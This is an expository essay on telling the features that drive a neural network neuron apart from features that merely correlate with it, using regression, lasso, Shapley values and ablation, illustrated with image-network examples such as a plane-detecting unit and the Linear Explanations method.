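# Correlational and causal explanations of neuron activations

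## The difference between tracking a neuron and driving it

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the values it receives, and passes that number on. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, but nobody chooses what each neuron responds to. Researchers have to find that out afterwards, usually by recording the neuron's activation on many inputs and looking for something they can name that correlates with it.

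In a version of the image network VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, unit 150 fires on planes, although the training labels included only related scenes such as airfields, hangars and runways. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, marked the places where the unit's activation was in the top 1% and compared them with the areas that a separate vision model had outlined as plane. The overlap was 9.0% of the combined area, and "airplane" fitted best of 1,825 candidate concepts. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs that the network had not trained on. A simple cut-off on the unit's peak activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

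The neuron fires on pictures of planes, but the cause could be the plane or the sky. Planes in the air come with a wide stretch of plain blue or grey, and most other ImageNet subjects (dogs, tools, furniture) don't, so a neuron that responded only to open sky would pass a fair part of the ImageNet test. The overlap with the outlines is evidence against sky alone, because a sky neuron should be active all over the sky. But a neuron this deep in the network responds to a large part of the picture at every position, and it might fire only when there is sky around the plane. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes an image classifier that had learned to detect aeroplanes partly from uniform, sky-like colour along the top and bottom of the picture. Adding plain strips there raised the "aeroplane" score of pictures with no aeroplane. That result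 concerns a whole classifier rather than a single neuron like unit 150.

A feature is anything someone offers to explain a neuron's activation. It is usually a property of the input, such as "contains a plane", but can be a quantity inside the network. A feature is a driver if changing it while holding the other features fixed changes the activation. It is a proxy if it is not a driver but correlates with the activation because it occurs together with one. If unit 150 responds to planes but not to sky, plane is the driver and sky is a proxy. The roles could be reversed, or both could be drivers. A driver can also be the absence of something from the image. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) found that image networks use the absence of concepts as evidence. For example, a network may favour "Irish setter" partly because another breed's snout is absent.

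The usual way to connect features to a neuron is a regression. The researcher takes a set of inputs, the probing dataset, scores each one for every candidate feature, and looks for the weights that bring a sum like this closest to the recorded activations:

activation ≈ a + b × plane + c × sky

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes neurons this way, as weighted sums of a few named concepts. Researchers commonly use two numbers to measure how good such a fit is. R² is the share of the activation's variance that the fit accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the average, so it is 0 when the prediction is always the average and 1 when every prediction is perfect. The correlation score measures how closely the predicted activations rise and fall with the real ones on new inputs.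 Oikarinen and Weng use 70% of the probing dataset for fitting, 10% for tuning and the remaining 20% for computing this score.

Scoring over all those inputs is stricter than the older practice of showing people the pictures that activate a neuron most and asking whether a description fits them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this practice doesn't test whether the description covers weaker activations, or whether every input that fits the description activates the neuron. But computing a correlation score or an R² still requires no intervention. If every plane in the probing dataset had sky behind it, and no other picture contained sky, regressions on plane and on sky would make identical predictions and get identical scores.

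### Two causal questions and three interventions

A causal explanation of a neuron can cover what makes it fire or what its firing does to the network's output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat these as two halves of a description and would prefer to have both, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how neural networks compute their outputs. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which covers automatically written descriptions of internal units in language models, scores each half separately. The input score compares a unit's average activation on examples that should trigger it with its average on neutral ones. For the output score, the researchers amplify the unit while the model writes, and a second language model takes a multiple-choice test that measures how well the description captures the effect on the text.

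Knowing what a unit responds to is not enough to know how it affects the network's output, and vice versa. Unit 150 might respond only to planes but have no effect on later layers. Or it might respond to sky and strongly affect whether the network outputs the label "runway".

An intervention means setting a variable to a chosen value and observing what changes. The choice of variable determines which question the experiment answers. To find what drives a neuron, one has to change something upstream of it and observe its activation. In a recent example, *LINE* (2026) used an image-generating model to erase only the object named by a neuron's label from a photograph, then compared the neuron's activation before and after. For unit 150, the obvious pair of edits would be to remove only the plane and, separately, only the sky.

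Ablation looks the other way. The experimenter forces the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, and watches the output. In the notation of Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, the quantity of interest is

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is some measure of the output on input x, z₁ is the value that the neuron z takes naturally, and z₂ is the value that the experimenter imposes. The word "do" marks the imposing.

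Bau and colleagues ran ablations of this sort on the scene network. The four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts had snow, mountains, houses and trees as their best-matching concepts. Zeroing those four, out of 512 in the layer, cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Zeroing the twenty most important took it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely moved (53.3% to 52.6%). They concluded that the object detection in these neurons "is not spurious". The results are strong evidence that the network relies on these neurons when it labels ski resorts, but they don't settle what the neurons respond to. Removing a neuron that responded to smooth white slopes, or to bright ground under a pale sky, could reduce accuracy just as much, so the label "snow" still rests on the neuron's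 overlap with outlined snow.

The same paper also studies a network that generates pictures of churches, where ablation comes much closer to testing the label itself. The neurons in this network act before the picture exists, so calling one a "tree neuron" can only mean that it helps to draw trees, not that it detects them. Removing the twenty neurons that best matched trees reduced the tree pixels in the generated pictures by 53.3%.

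How well a neuron's activation predicts something can differ from how much the output depends on it. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks the same neurons of a language model in two ways. One ranking uses how much zeroing a neuron lowers the log-probability of the correct answer. The other, which doesn't alter the model, sorts each neuron's activations into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about which of two classes an input belongs to. The two rankings can disagree because they measure different properties of the same activation. Oikarinen and Weng found a related gap between the inputs that activate a neuron most and the inputs on which it matters. When they zeroed the neurons of ResNet-50, an image network, one at a time, the 15 most activating images, the only ones that one popular explanation method uses, accounted for an average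 of 0.258% of a neuron's total effect.

Another intervention replaces a neuron's activation with the one its explanation predicts. Oikarinen and Weng compute the predicted activation for each picture, rescale it, put it into the running network, and measure how far the network's loss (its penalty for wrong or unsure answers) moves from its original value. They call this ablation scoring, although they don't set the neuron to zero. A score of 1 means that the loss on each picture stays the same, and a score of 0 means that the predictions do no better than always using the neuron's average activation. By this measure, the explanations were poor substitutes for neurons in the last block of ResNet-50, where Oikarinen and Weng's best method averaged 0.07 and the earlier methods they tested reached about 0.02 at most.

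A high score would not have shown that the explanation named the features that drive the neuron. If sky predicted unit 150 perfectly on the test pictures, a sky-based substitute would feed the later layers exactly the numbers they normally get, and the score would be 1 whatever made the real neuron fire. A low score also doesn't show whether a given feature drives the neuron, since an explanation may name one true driver and miss several others. The replacement tests whether the approximation is good enough for the rest of the network on those inputs.

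### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl arranges such questions on a ladder with three rungs, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactual, or seeing, doing and imagining (*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, 2018). An example of an association is that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. What would happen to floss sales if the shop doubled the price of floss is a question about an intervention, and old sales figures alone can't settle it, because past price rises happened under different conditions. Whether the aspirin stopped this headache is a counterfactual question, because it depends on what would have happened in this one case without the aspirin. For unit 150, the three questions are whether its activation is higher on pictures with planes, whether removing planes from pictures lowers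 it, and whether the unit would have fired on this particular picture had the plane not been there.

Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself answer a question on a higher one, and Pearl adds that this is true however much data there is. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observations do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions. The way around this is to add assumptions about which variables influence which. Sometimes the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one answer, which is then said to be identified.

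Most explanations of neurons are correlational. A common method collects the inputs that activate a neuron most and looks for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues list several problems with this method. People read familiar concepts into the examples. The explanation can also change with the dataset, as in one study of the language model BERT, where annotators gave the same internal direction dramatically different meanings depending on which texts the examples came from. The method yields plausible explanations even for directions that researchers pick arbitrarily. Sharkey and colleagues trace many of these problems to the fact that such examples "merely provide correlational explanations for the activation of a network component". They say causal explanations need other methods, such as attribution, which estimates how much each upstream variable contributes to the activation. They also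 warn that many of those methods only approximate the effect they are meant to measure.

The passage is about top-activating examples, but its reasoning also applies to a regression on the whole probing dataset. The regression uses far more of the recorded data, including weak activations, but it still does not set any variable to a chosen value. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They count it as association when a written description predicts an internal unit's activity on held-out text, and they object when researchers then claim that the unit stands for the concept described.

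### Known wiring, unnamed features

Hesse and colleagues describe a network as a chain of assignments in which each layer is a fixed function of the layer before it, with no noise, so the same picture always produces the same activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Abstraction* that all the low-level causal facts are, in this sense, already known. Experimenters can also measure and set all of these low-level variables exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

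Counterfactual questions, the top rung of Pearl's ladder, seem easier to answer for neural networks than for most other systems. Anyone with a copy of the network can run the same picture again with some pixels or activations altered, whereas a doctor can't give a patient the same headache again and withhold the aspirin. Joshi and colleagues argue, however, that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their caution is easiest to accept for claims about concepts, because a rerun can show what would have happened had one pixel been black, but researchers usually want to know what would have happened had a concept been absent.

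A network takes pixel values as input and has no built-in variable for "plane" or "sky", and a plane is a loose family of pixel patterns. Hesse and colleagues therefore represent a concept's presence as a variable, 0 or 1, separate from the rest of the picture, and compare the neuron's activation at the two values. In theory, the rest of the picture stays fixed. In a photograph, however, something has to fill the area where the plane was. Filling it with sky adds to a feature that was supposed to stay constant, and a grey patch may itself activate or suppress the neuron. Earlier work on handwritten digits could treat black pixels as the absence of a feature, but Hesse and colleagues note that black pixels can be meaningful in a natural photograph.

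## When a regression can single out the driver, in theory

Under some conditions, correlations are enough to tell a driver from a proxy. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) objects to regression-based explanations of networks because regression "only learns correlations in data", which is a fair warning.

Suppose the list of features includes every driver, the researcher has scored every feature exactly, the activation is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others. Since the network has no randomness, the neuron's true weights, with a zero for every proxy, reproduce each recorded activation exactly. No other weights do, because two different sets of weights can give the same predictions on every input only if one feature is an exact weighted sum of the others. Multiple regression finds the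 weights with the smallest squared error, so it returns the true ones and gives every proxy a coefficient of zero.

Suppose a neuron's activation is a = 2D, where D is its only driver, and a proxy P has a correlation of 0.9 with D. If unit 150 responded only to planes, D could be the amount of plane in the picture and P the amount of sky. Suppose also that D and P each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a regression on one feature, the coefficient is the feature's covariance with the activation divided by the feature's variance, which for P is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The activation has a variance of 4, so R² is 1.8² / 4 = 0.81. A researcher who tried only sky would therefore get a good fit, even though sky doesn't drive the neuron.

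With both features in the regression, the two coefficients have to satisfy two equations at once:

b_D + 0.9 b_P = 2

0.9 b_D + b_P = 1.8

The right-hand sides are the covariances of D and P with the activation. The only solution is b_D = 2 and b_P = 0, and R² is 1. P is as strongly correlated with the activation as before, but it adds nothing to a prediction that already uses D.

### Missing drivers

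The fit on P alone went wrong because it left out the driver. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, give a formula for this error in linear models. If Z is a common cause of X and Y, a regression of Y on X alone gives the coefficient

λ_XY + λ_ZX λ_ZY

where each λ is the direct effect of the first variable on the second. Adding Z to the regression removes the second term. With P as X, D as Z and the activation as Y, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. (A plane doesn't cause the sky behind it, but the algebra needs only the correlation.)

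Cinelli and colleagues warn against adding every feature that might matter, and a small change to the example shows why. Suppose the neuron has a second driver, E, so that a = 2D + E. E has a variance of 1, is uncorrelated with D, and has a correlation of 0.3 with P. Nobody has thought of E, so it is not on the list. A regression on D alone gives the correct coefficient of 2, with an R² of 0.80. If the researcher then adds P, perhaps to rule out the sky, the coefficient of D falls to 0.58, P gets a coefficient of 1.58, and R² rises to 0.89.

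The error is large because D and P are highly correlated. D accounts for 81% of P's variance, and all of P's covariance with E is in the remaining 19%, so P's coefficient is 0.3 / 0.19 = 1.58. D's coefficient falls to compensate. Cinelli and colleagues discuss this pattern as M-bias. The wrong regression has the higher R², so anyone choosing between the two by R² would pick it.

A missing driver does not bias the coefficients if it is uncorrelated with everything on the list. If E had been unrelated to P as well as D, the coefficients would have stayed at 2 and 0, with R² at 0.80. A high R² is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for correct coefficients.

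### Noisy measurements

Go back to a = 2D, with D on the list, but suppose that the scores for D contain independent random errors with variance v. The variance of the scores is then 1 + v, and the first of the two equations becomes (1 + v) b_D + 0.9 b_P = 2. Writing ρ for the correlation between D and P, the solution is

b_D = 2(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + v)

b_P = 2ρv / (1 − ρ² + v)

With v = 0.5, the coefficients are about 0.55 for D and 1.30 for P, and R² is about 0.86. Changing P alone would still not change the activation. No linear fit to these scores predicts the activation better, though. The errors have removed some of the information about D, and P restores part of it because P usually accompanies D.

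A little noise is enough to give the proxy the larger coefficient. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that is real. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) put the conventionally acceptable reliability for a psychological scale at around 0.8. In the example, that corresponds to v = 0.25, which gives the proxy a coefficient of 1.02 and the driver 0.86.

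Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings. Both rise on hot days, so they are correlated, and adjusting for the recorded temperature removes the correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni then simulated 120 days on which the researcher has only people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4. Adjusting for these ratings lowered the correlation only from 0.49 to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales seemed to contribute to drownings independently of temperature 92% of the time.

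More data makes such mistakes more likely. The formulas above give the coefficients that an unlimited dataset would produce, so a larger sample only brings the estimates closer to those wrong values. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with 30,000 observations, weak correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a standard significance test gives a false positive for the irrelevant variable 25% of the time, five times the intended rate. At a reliability of 0.4, this happens 76% of the time.

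A researcher who knows the variance of the errors can correct for it. Replacing 1.5 with 1 in the first equation recovers the coefficients 2 and 0, and structural equation models, which Westfall and Yarkoni recommend, apply the same idea more generally. But the correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to P. Suppose that whoever scores the pictures for "plane" is influenced by the sky, so that the recorded score is D + 0.3P. The regression then gives coefficients of 2 for the plane score and −0.6 for sky, with an R² of 1, and sky seems to suppress the neuron when it has no effect on it. Vision models that score pictures for named concepts could easily make errors of this kind, since they are given the same pictures of planes against skies.

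In every row of this table, changing P alone would leave the activation unchanged.

| Neuron | Features in the fit | Coefficient of D | Coefficient of P | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2D | P | – | 1.80 | 0.81 |
| a = 2D | D and P | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| a = 2D + E | D | 2.00 | – | 0.80 |
| a = 2D + E | D and P | 0.58 | 1.58 | 0.89 |
| a = 2D | D with noise | 1.33 | – | 0.67 |
| a = 2D | D with noise, and P | 0.55 | 1.30 | 0.86 |

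### Exact dependence and the wrong functional form

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, write the coefficients of a linear regression as

β = E[XX′]⁻¹ E[XY]

where X is the list of features, Y is the response and E is an average over the data. The matrix E[XX′] holds the averages of the features' products with one another. It has no inverse if one feature is an exact combination of others, and then the formula has no unique answer. If the correlation between D and P were 1, both equations for the example would reduce to b_D + b_P = 2. Coefficients of 2 and 0 would fit perfectly, and so would 0 and 2, or 1 and 1.

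Some exact dependences exist only because of which pictures are in the probing dataset. If every plane in it has sky behind it, adding pictures of planes without sky can remove the dependence. Other dependences hold by definition. A square on a game board is empty, black or white, so the three scores always add up to 1, and no input can change one without changing another.

A regression can also assume the wrong shape. Buja and colleagues split the response into a linear part, a nonlinear remainder and noise, and show that when the nonlinear remainder isn't zero, the coefficients depend on which inputs the dataset contains. For example, if a neuron computes D² and the inputs are spread evenly between D = 0 and D = 1, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1. If the inputs are spread evenly between D = 1 and D = 2, the slope is 3. Two researchers could therefore study the same neuron,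 make no mistakes and report coefficients that differ by a factor of three.

A regression that assumes the wrong shape can also give weight to a proxy. Many artificial neurons output zero whenever their total input is negative. Let a be 2D when D is positive and 0 otherwise, and let D take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. Suppose that in the recorded inputs P is 1 whenever D is −1 or 1, and 0 whenever D is 0. On all these inputs the activation equals D + P, so the regression returns coefficients of 1 and 1 with an R² of 1, although P has no effect on the activation and isn't even correlated with D. A decision tree that used only D would fit the recorded data equally well. An input with D = −1 and P = 0 would separate the two models, because the regression predicts an activation of −1 and the neuron would output 0, but the dataset contains no such input.

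Even when the response is curved, P still gets a coefficient of zero if its average value follows a straight line as D changes, as it does when P and D have a joint normal distribution.

In all these examples, P gets its coefficient from its relationship with other features or with errors in the data. If an experimenter sets P at random, independently of everything else, its expected coefficient is zero, even when a driver is missing or the scores for D are noisy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also apply their objection to methods that fit a regression to altered copies of an input. That seems too broad, because whoever alters the inputs also decides how the features correlate.

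### Features downstream of the neuron

A property of a photograph can't be an effect of the neuron that responds to it, but a quantity inside the network can, such as the activation of a later neuron or the network's final score for "airliner". In a language model, the text itself can also be an effect of a neuron, if the model wrote it.

Suppose the neuron again computes 2D + E, where D and E are independent and E is missing from the list. A regression on D alone gives the correct coefficient of 2, with an R² of 0.80. Adding Q, a later quantity equal to the activation plus independent noise of variance 1, lowers the coefficient of D to 1, gives Q a coefficient of 0.5, and raises R² to 0.90. Yet changing Q would not affect the activation, because Q comes after it. The coefficient of D falls because, among inputs with the same Q, those with more D tend to have less E, so D seems to matter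 less than it does.

Cinelli and colleagues class such variables as bad controls and note that selecting data by such a variable can have the same effect as adding it to the regression. One of their examples is research on childhood nutrition and adult height that relies on army records. Taller men may have had better opportunities in civilian life and enlisted less often, so the records cover a group selected partly by height. A probing dataset of the pictures that activate a neuron most has the same flaw to a greater degree, since the pictures are chosen by activation alone.

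If the list contains every driver, scored exactly and in the right form, Q gets a coefficient of zero, like any proxy. Q does harm when one of these conditions fails, as is usually the case with real neurons.

### Why lasso can keep a proxy

Researchers who start from hundreds of candidate features rarely want hundreds of coefficients. A common solution is lasso, a regression that drops weak features. It minimises

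Σ (activation − prediction)² + λ Σ |b_j|

where the second term is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. A larger λ sets more of them to exactly zero. It may seem that lasso should at least get rid of proxies in the favourable case, where ordinary regression already gives them zero. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, prove that it sometimes can't, however much data there is.

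Their test is the irrepresentable condition. Take a feature that is not a driver and regress it on the true drivers. Add up the resulting coefficients, counting each as positive if that driver raises the response and negative if it lowers it. If the total lies between −1 and 1 for every non-driver, lasso with a suitable penalty will find the right features given enough data. If the total lies outside that range for any of them, it won't do so reliably. (The boundary cases need more care, which is why Zhao and Yu call the condition "almost" necessary and sufficient.)

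In the original example, P has a correlation of 0.9 with a single driver, so the total is 0.9 and lasso can drop P. Now take a = D1 + D2, where the two drivers are independent with variance 1, and a proxy P that has variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.6 with each driver. Regressing P on the drivers gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6, which total 1.2 and break the condition.

The penalty itself causes the failure. Giving P a small coefficient δ allows lasso to cut 0.6δ from the coefficient of each of the two drivers, so the sum of the coefficients falls by 0.2δ. The squared error rises, but it grows with δ², so for a small enough δ the reduction in the penalty is always larger. With the single driver, the same change would add δ to the sum and remove only 0.9δ, so lasso leaves P out.

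The coefficients can be worked out exactly for an unlimited dataset. Write μ for λ divided by twice the number of inputs. When μ is between 0.7 and 1.2, lasso selects P and neither of the drivers. Below 0.7 it selects all three, with

b_D1 = b_D2 = 1 − 1.43μ

b_P = 0.71μ

At μ = 0.1, for example, each driver has a coefficient of 0.86 and the proxy P has one of 0.07. P's coefficient reaches zero only when μ = 0, where lasso is the same as ordinary regression.

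Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 observations and a proxy that had a coefficient of 2/3 on each of the two drivers. When both drivers raised the response, lasso picked the proxy first and never dropped it. When one driver raised the response and the other lowered it, the two coefficients cancelled and lasso correctly left the proxy out.

They also drew random correlation patterns to see how often the condition holds. With 8 candidate features and one driver, it always held. With 256 candidates, it held in 19.5% of cases when there were 32 drivers and in none when there were 64. Random patterns differ from those of real concepts, so these percentages don't apply to any particular neuron, but relying on lasso is clearly risky when the list of overlapping concepts is long.

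As an alternative, Zhao and Yu note that one can run an ordinary regression and discard coefficients below a threshold, provided there are more observations than features. One can also use lasso for a first selection and then search for the best subset of the remaining features. These methods solve the problem that the penalty creates, but they don't help with missing drivers or noisy scores, which give the proxy a real coefficient before any selection begins.

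### Observational and interventional Shapley values

A similar dispute concerns Shapley values, which divide a model's output on a single input among that input's features. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a model, it adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

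Researchers disagree about how to define the expected output when only some features are known. Observational Shapley values condition on the known features by averaging the output over recorded inputs that share their values. Interventional Shapley values set the known features to their values and draw the missing ones from the whole dataset, ignoring any correlation between known and missing features.

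For a = 2D, an input where D and P are both 1 has an activation of 2. The average activation is 0, so there are 2 units to divide between D and P. With conditioning, suppose the expected value of D given P is 0.9P. If D comes first, it gets 2 and P gets 0. If P comes first, knowing that P is 1 raises the expected activation to 1.8, so P gets 1.8 and D gets the remaining 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives 1.1 for D and 0.9 for P. With intervention, setting P to 1 doesn't change the expected activation in either order, so D gets 2 and P gets 0.

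Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for intervention using an even simpler case, in which a model outputs its first feature and ignores its second, and the two always agree in the data. Conditioning gives the ignored feature half of the credit. Janzing and colleagues treat the numbers that enter a model as the causes of its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find one input's effect, they set it and leave the others with their usual distribution, which is what the interventional version does. SHAP, a widely used software package, had defined its values by conditioning and approximated them with the interventional calculation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is the right quantity.

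Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains what goes wrong with conditioning. With two features, the observational values are the average of the credits under two causal assumptions, that D causes P and that P causes D. These assumptions can't both be true, and both may be false. In the example, D and P get credits of 2 and 0 under the first assumption, and 0.2 and 1.8 under the second.

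On the other side, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating correlated features as independent can give very wrong explanations, and they developed better ways to estimate the conditional averages. In a simulation with ten features, their best method cut the average error from 1.18 to 0.20. They also studied a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that lowered the predicted risk most under the standard method raised it most under theirs. The simulations can't settle the dispute, because Aas and colleagues measure error against the conditional values, and the dispute is about whether those are the right target.

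A better argument for conditioning is that intervention can create impossible inputs, such as someone under 16 with a driving licence. The model never saw such people in training, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Rozenfeld, who gives this example but favours intervention, regards this as a practical problem that can often be at least partly fixed, whereas crediting a feature the model doesn't use is an error of principle. That seems right if the aim is to find a neuron's drivers.

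Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think that the choice between interventional and observational rankings depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision. In a test on a large set of loans, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. A biologist may instead want to find the genes behind a drug response. To test this case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso model. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditioning spreads the credit back over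 the group.

A researcher who fits a regression to a neuron is closer to the biologist than to the loan applicant, because the regression is only a tool for explaining the neuron. For a linear model, an interventional Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. In the noisy fit above, this gives P a credit of 1.30 per unit, which is correct for the regression but wrong for the neuron. Observational values may help shortlist features to test, but they can't show which of them the neuron responds to.

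Intervening on the network itself avoids confusing the fit with the neuron, but Janzing and colleagues' guarantee covers a model's actual inputs, which for an image network are pixels rather than planes or sky. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. They add that most attribution methods measure associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

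### Choosing the features

Every calculation so far began with a list of features that someone had drawn up. Only features on that list can count as drivers, and a regression can't validate the list.

In the earlier example where a = 2D and D and P are scored exactly, regression gives coefficients of 2 and 0, and P is a proxy. The same pictures can also be described with P and a new feature T = D − P, the amount by which plane exceeds sky. Since D = T + P, the activation is 2T + 2P, and regression on T and P gives coefficients of 2 and 2, again with an R² of 1. P is now a driver, although the neuron, the pictures and the predictions are the same. Its new coefficient is correct because raising the sky score while holding T fixed also raises the plane score, which changes the activation.

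Most people would prefer D and P, because one can paint more sky into a picture without adding a plane. That reason is sensible, but it comes from a judgement about which changes are meaningful, not from the regression. Defining each feature takes similar judgements. "Plane" may or may not include a toy, a wing seen from a cabin window or a speck in the distance, and each definition produces different scores and possibly different coefficients.

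More formal methods still require a choice, but at a different step. If an algorithm extracts features automatically, someone still has to choose the data, the algorithm and the constraints on what counts as a feature, such as requiring features to be independent. Cinelli and colleagues can sort variables into good and bad controls once they have a causal diagram, but they say that the analyst has to supply the structural knowledge behind it. Someone also has to decide what the variables are before drawing the diagram.

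Researchers can use recorded data to rule out some lists of features. If two pictures have identical scores on every feature but different activations, either the list is missing something or some of the scores are wrong. The data can't be used to choose between lists that pass this test, such as D with P and T with P. That choice is subjective, but researchers can let others challenge it by defining each feature in writing, checking a sample of the scores by hand and publishing the labelling procedure along with the fit.

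## Regressions of image-model neurons on named concepts

In 2024 Oikarinen and Weng introduced Linear Explanations, an automatic method that regresses every neuron in a layer of an image network on concepts from a list of several thousand. Earlier automatic methods usually gave a neuron a single label or a short phrase, and most used only its strongest activations. Researchers had also used regression in the opposite direction, in linear probes, which use the activations of many neurons to predict whether a concept is present.

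Oikarinen and Weng base their case for using the whole activation range on the ablations of ResNet-50 in which the 15 most activating pictures accounted for only about 0.26% of a neuron's effect. The top tenth of the 50,000 pictures accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Each of those 15 pictures mattered almost nine times as much as an average picture, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total effect.

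### From concept scores to a short formula

The method starts with a table that has a row for every concept and a column for every picture. Each entry estimates the probability that the concept is present in the picture. Oikarinen and Weng fill the table in two ways. One version uses the dataset's own class labels together with broader categories, so a picture labelled "lemur" also counts as "mammal". The other uses SigLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text:

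probability = σ(a × match + a × b)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constants a and b are the same for all concepts, and Oikarinen and Weng chose them so that the probabilities match ImageNet's labels as closely as possible. The SigLIP version has 8,438 candidate concepts, taken from class names, the labels of the annotated image dataset Broden, and a list of English nouns.

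The next step is a regression with a penalty on the size of the weights w:

Σ (activation − prediction)² + λ (0.99 Σ |w_j| + 0.005 Σ w_j²)

This is lasso with a small extra term. Oikarinen and Weng found it hard to get stable formulas of about five concepts this way, so they added a greedy search. Each round takes the ten unused concepts with the highest weights, tries adding each one to an ordinary regression, and keeps the one that gives the highest correlation on the tuning data. The search stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no concept improves the correlation by more than 0.02. The final weights come from the ordinary regression, so the penalty affects which concepts are selected but doesn't shrink their coefficients. The SigLIP version used an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron in the last block of ResNet-50.

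For one randomly selected neuron, the label version produced

activation ≈ 2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44

A concept can be missing from such a formula and still drive the neuron's activation. Raising the correlation from 0.38 to 0.40 raises R² from 0.144 to 0.160. A concept that covers a single ImageNet class appears in one picture in a thousand, so if it is unrelated to the concepts already chosen, it would have to raise the activation by about four standard deviations to increase R² that much. The tuning data contain only about five pictures of each class, so chance also affects which rare concepts are included in the formula.

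Concepts that suppress a neuron are even more likely to be left out, because the search ranks concepts by weight and those with negative weights come last. Hesse and colleagues also point out that Linear Explanations uses activations recorded after the network has replaced negative values with zero. Unless something else is exciting the neuron, a concept that suppresses it looks the same as one that has no effect. Suppression seems to be common in ResNet-50. For each neuron in the last layer, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted in a small patch of the kind that activated it least. The average activation fell from 0.18 to 0.03, while random patches lowered it only to 0.16.

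### Correlation and ablation scores

Oikarinen and Weng compute both scores on 10,000 test pictures, using a second, larger SigLIP model to estimate which concepts are present. The ablation score, which tests the predictions as a substitute for the neuron, has the formula

ablation score = 1 − Σ |L(predicted) − L(real)| / Σ |L(average) − L(real)|

L is the network's loss on a picture when the neuron is set to its real, predicted or average activation. The sums are over the test pictures. Because of the absolute values, a substitution that lowers the loss counts against the explanation as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

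The table gives the average scores for ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect matches neurons to words using an image-text model, Network Dissection compares activations with outlined concepts, and MILAN writes a phrase about the strongest activations. The last column gives the ablation score estimated from the correlation r alone.

| Method | Correlation score | Ablation score | 1 − √(1 − r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
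| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Linear Explanations, labels | 0.292 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

Across all these methods, Oikarinen and Weng found a clear quadratic relationship between the correlation and ablation scores. A rough calculation predicts this relationship if the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation. When predictions have correlation r with the activation, their errors after the best rescaling have a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of the activation. The ablation score should then be about 1 − √(1 − r²), which is close to r²/2 when r is small. This estimate matches the scores of both versions of Linear Explanations almost exactly. It is too low for the weakest methods, perhaps partly because a few well-explained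 neurons raise the average of r² more than they raise the average of r. Although the ablation score involves an intervention on the network, here it adds little information beyond the correlation.

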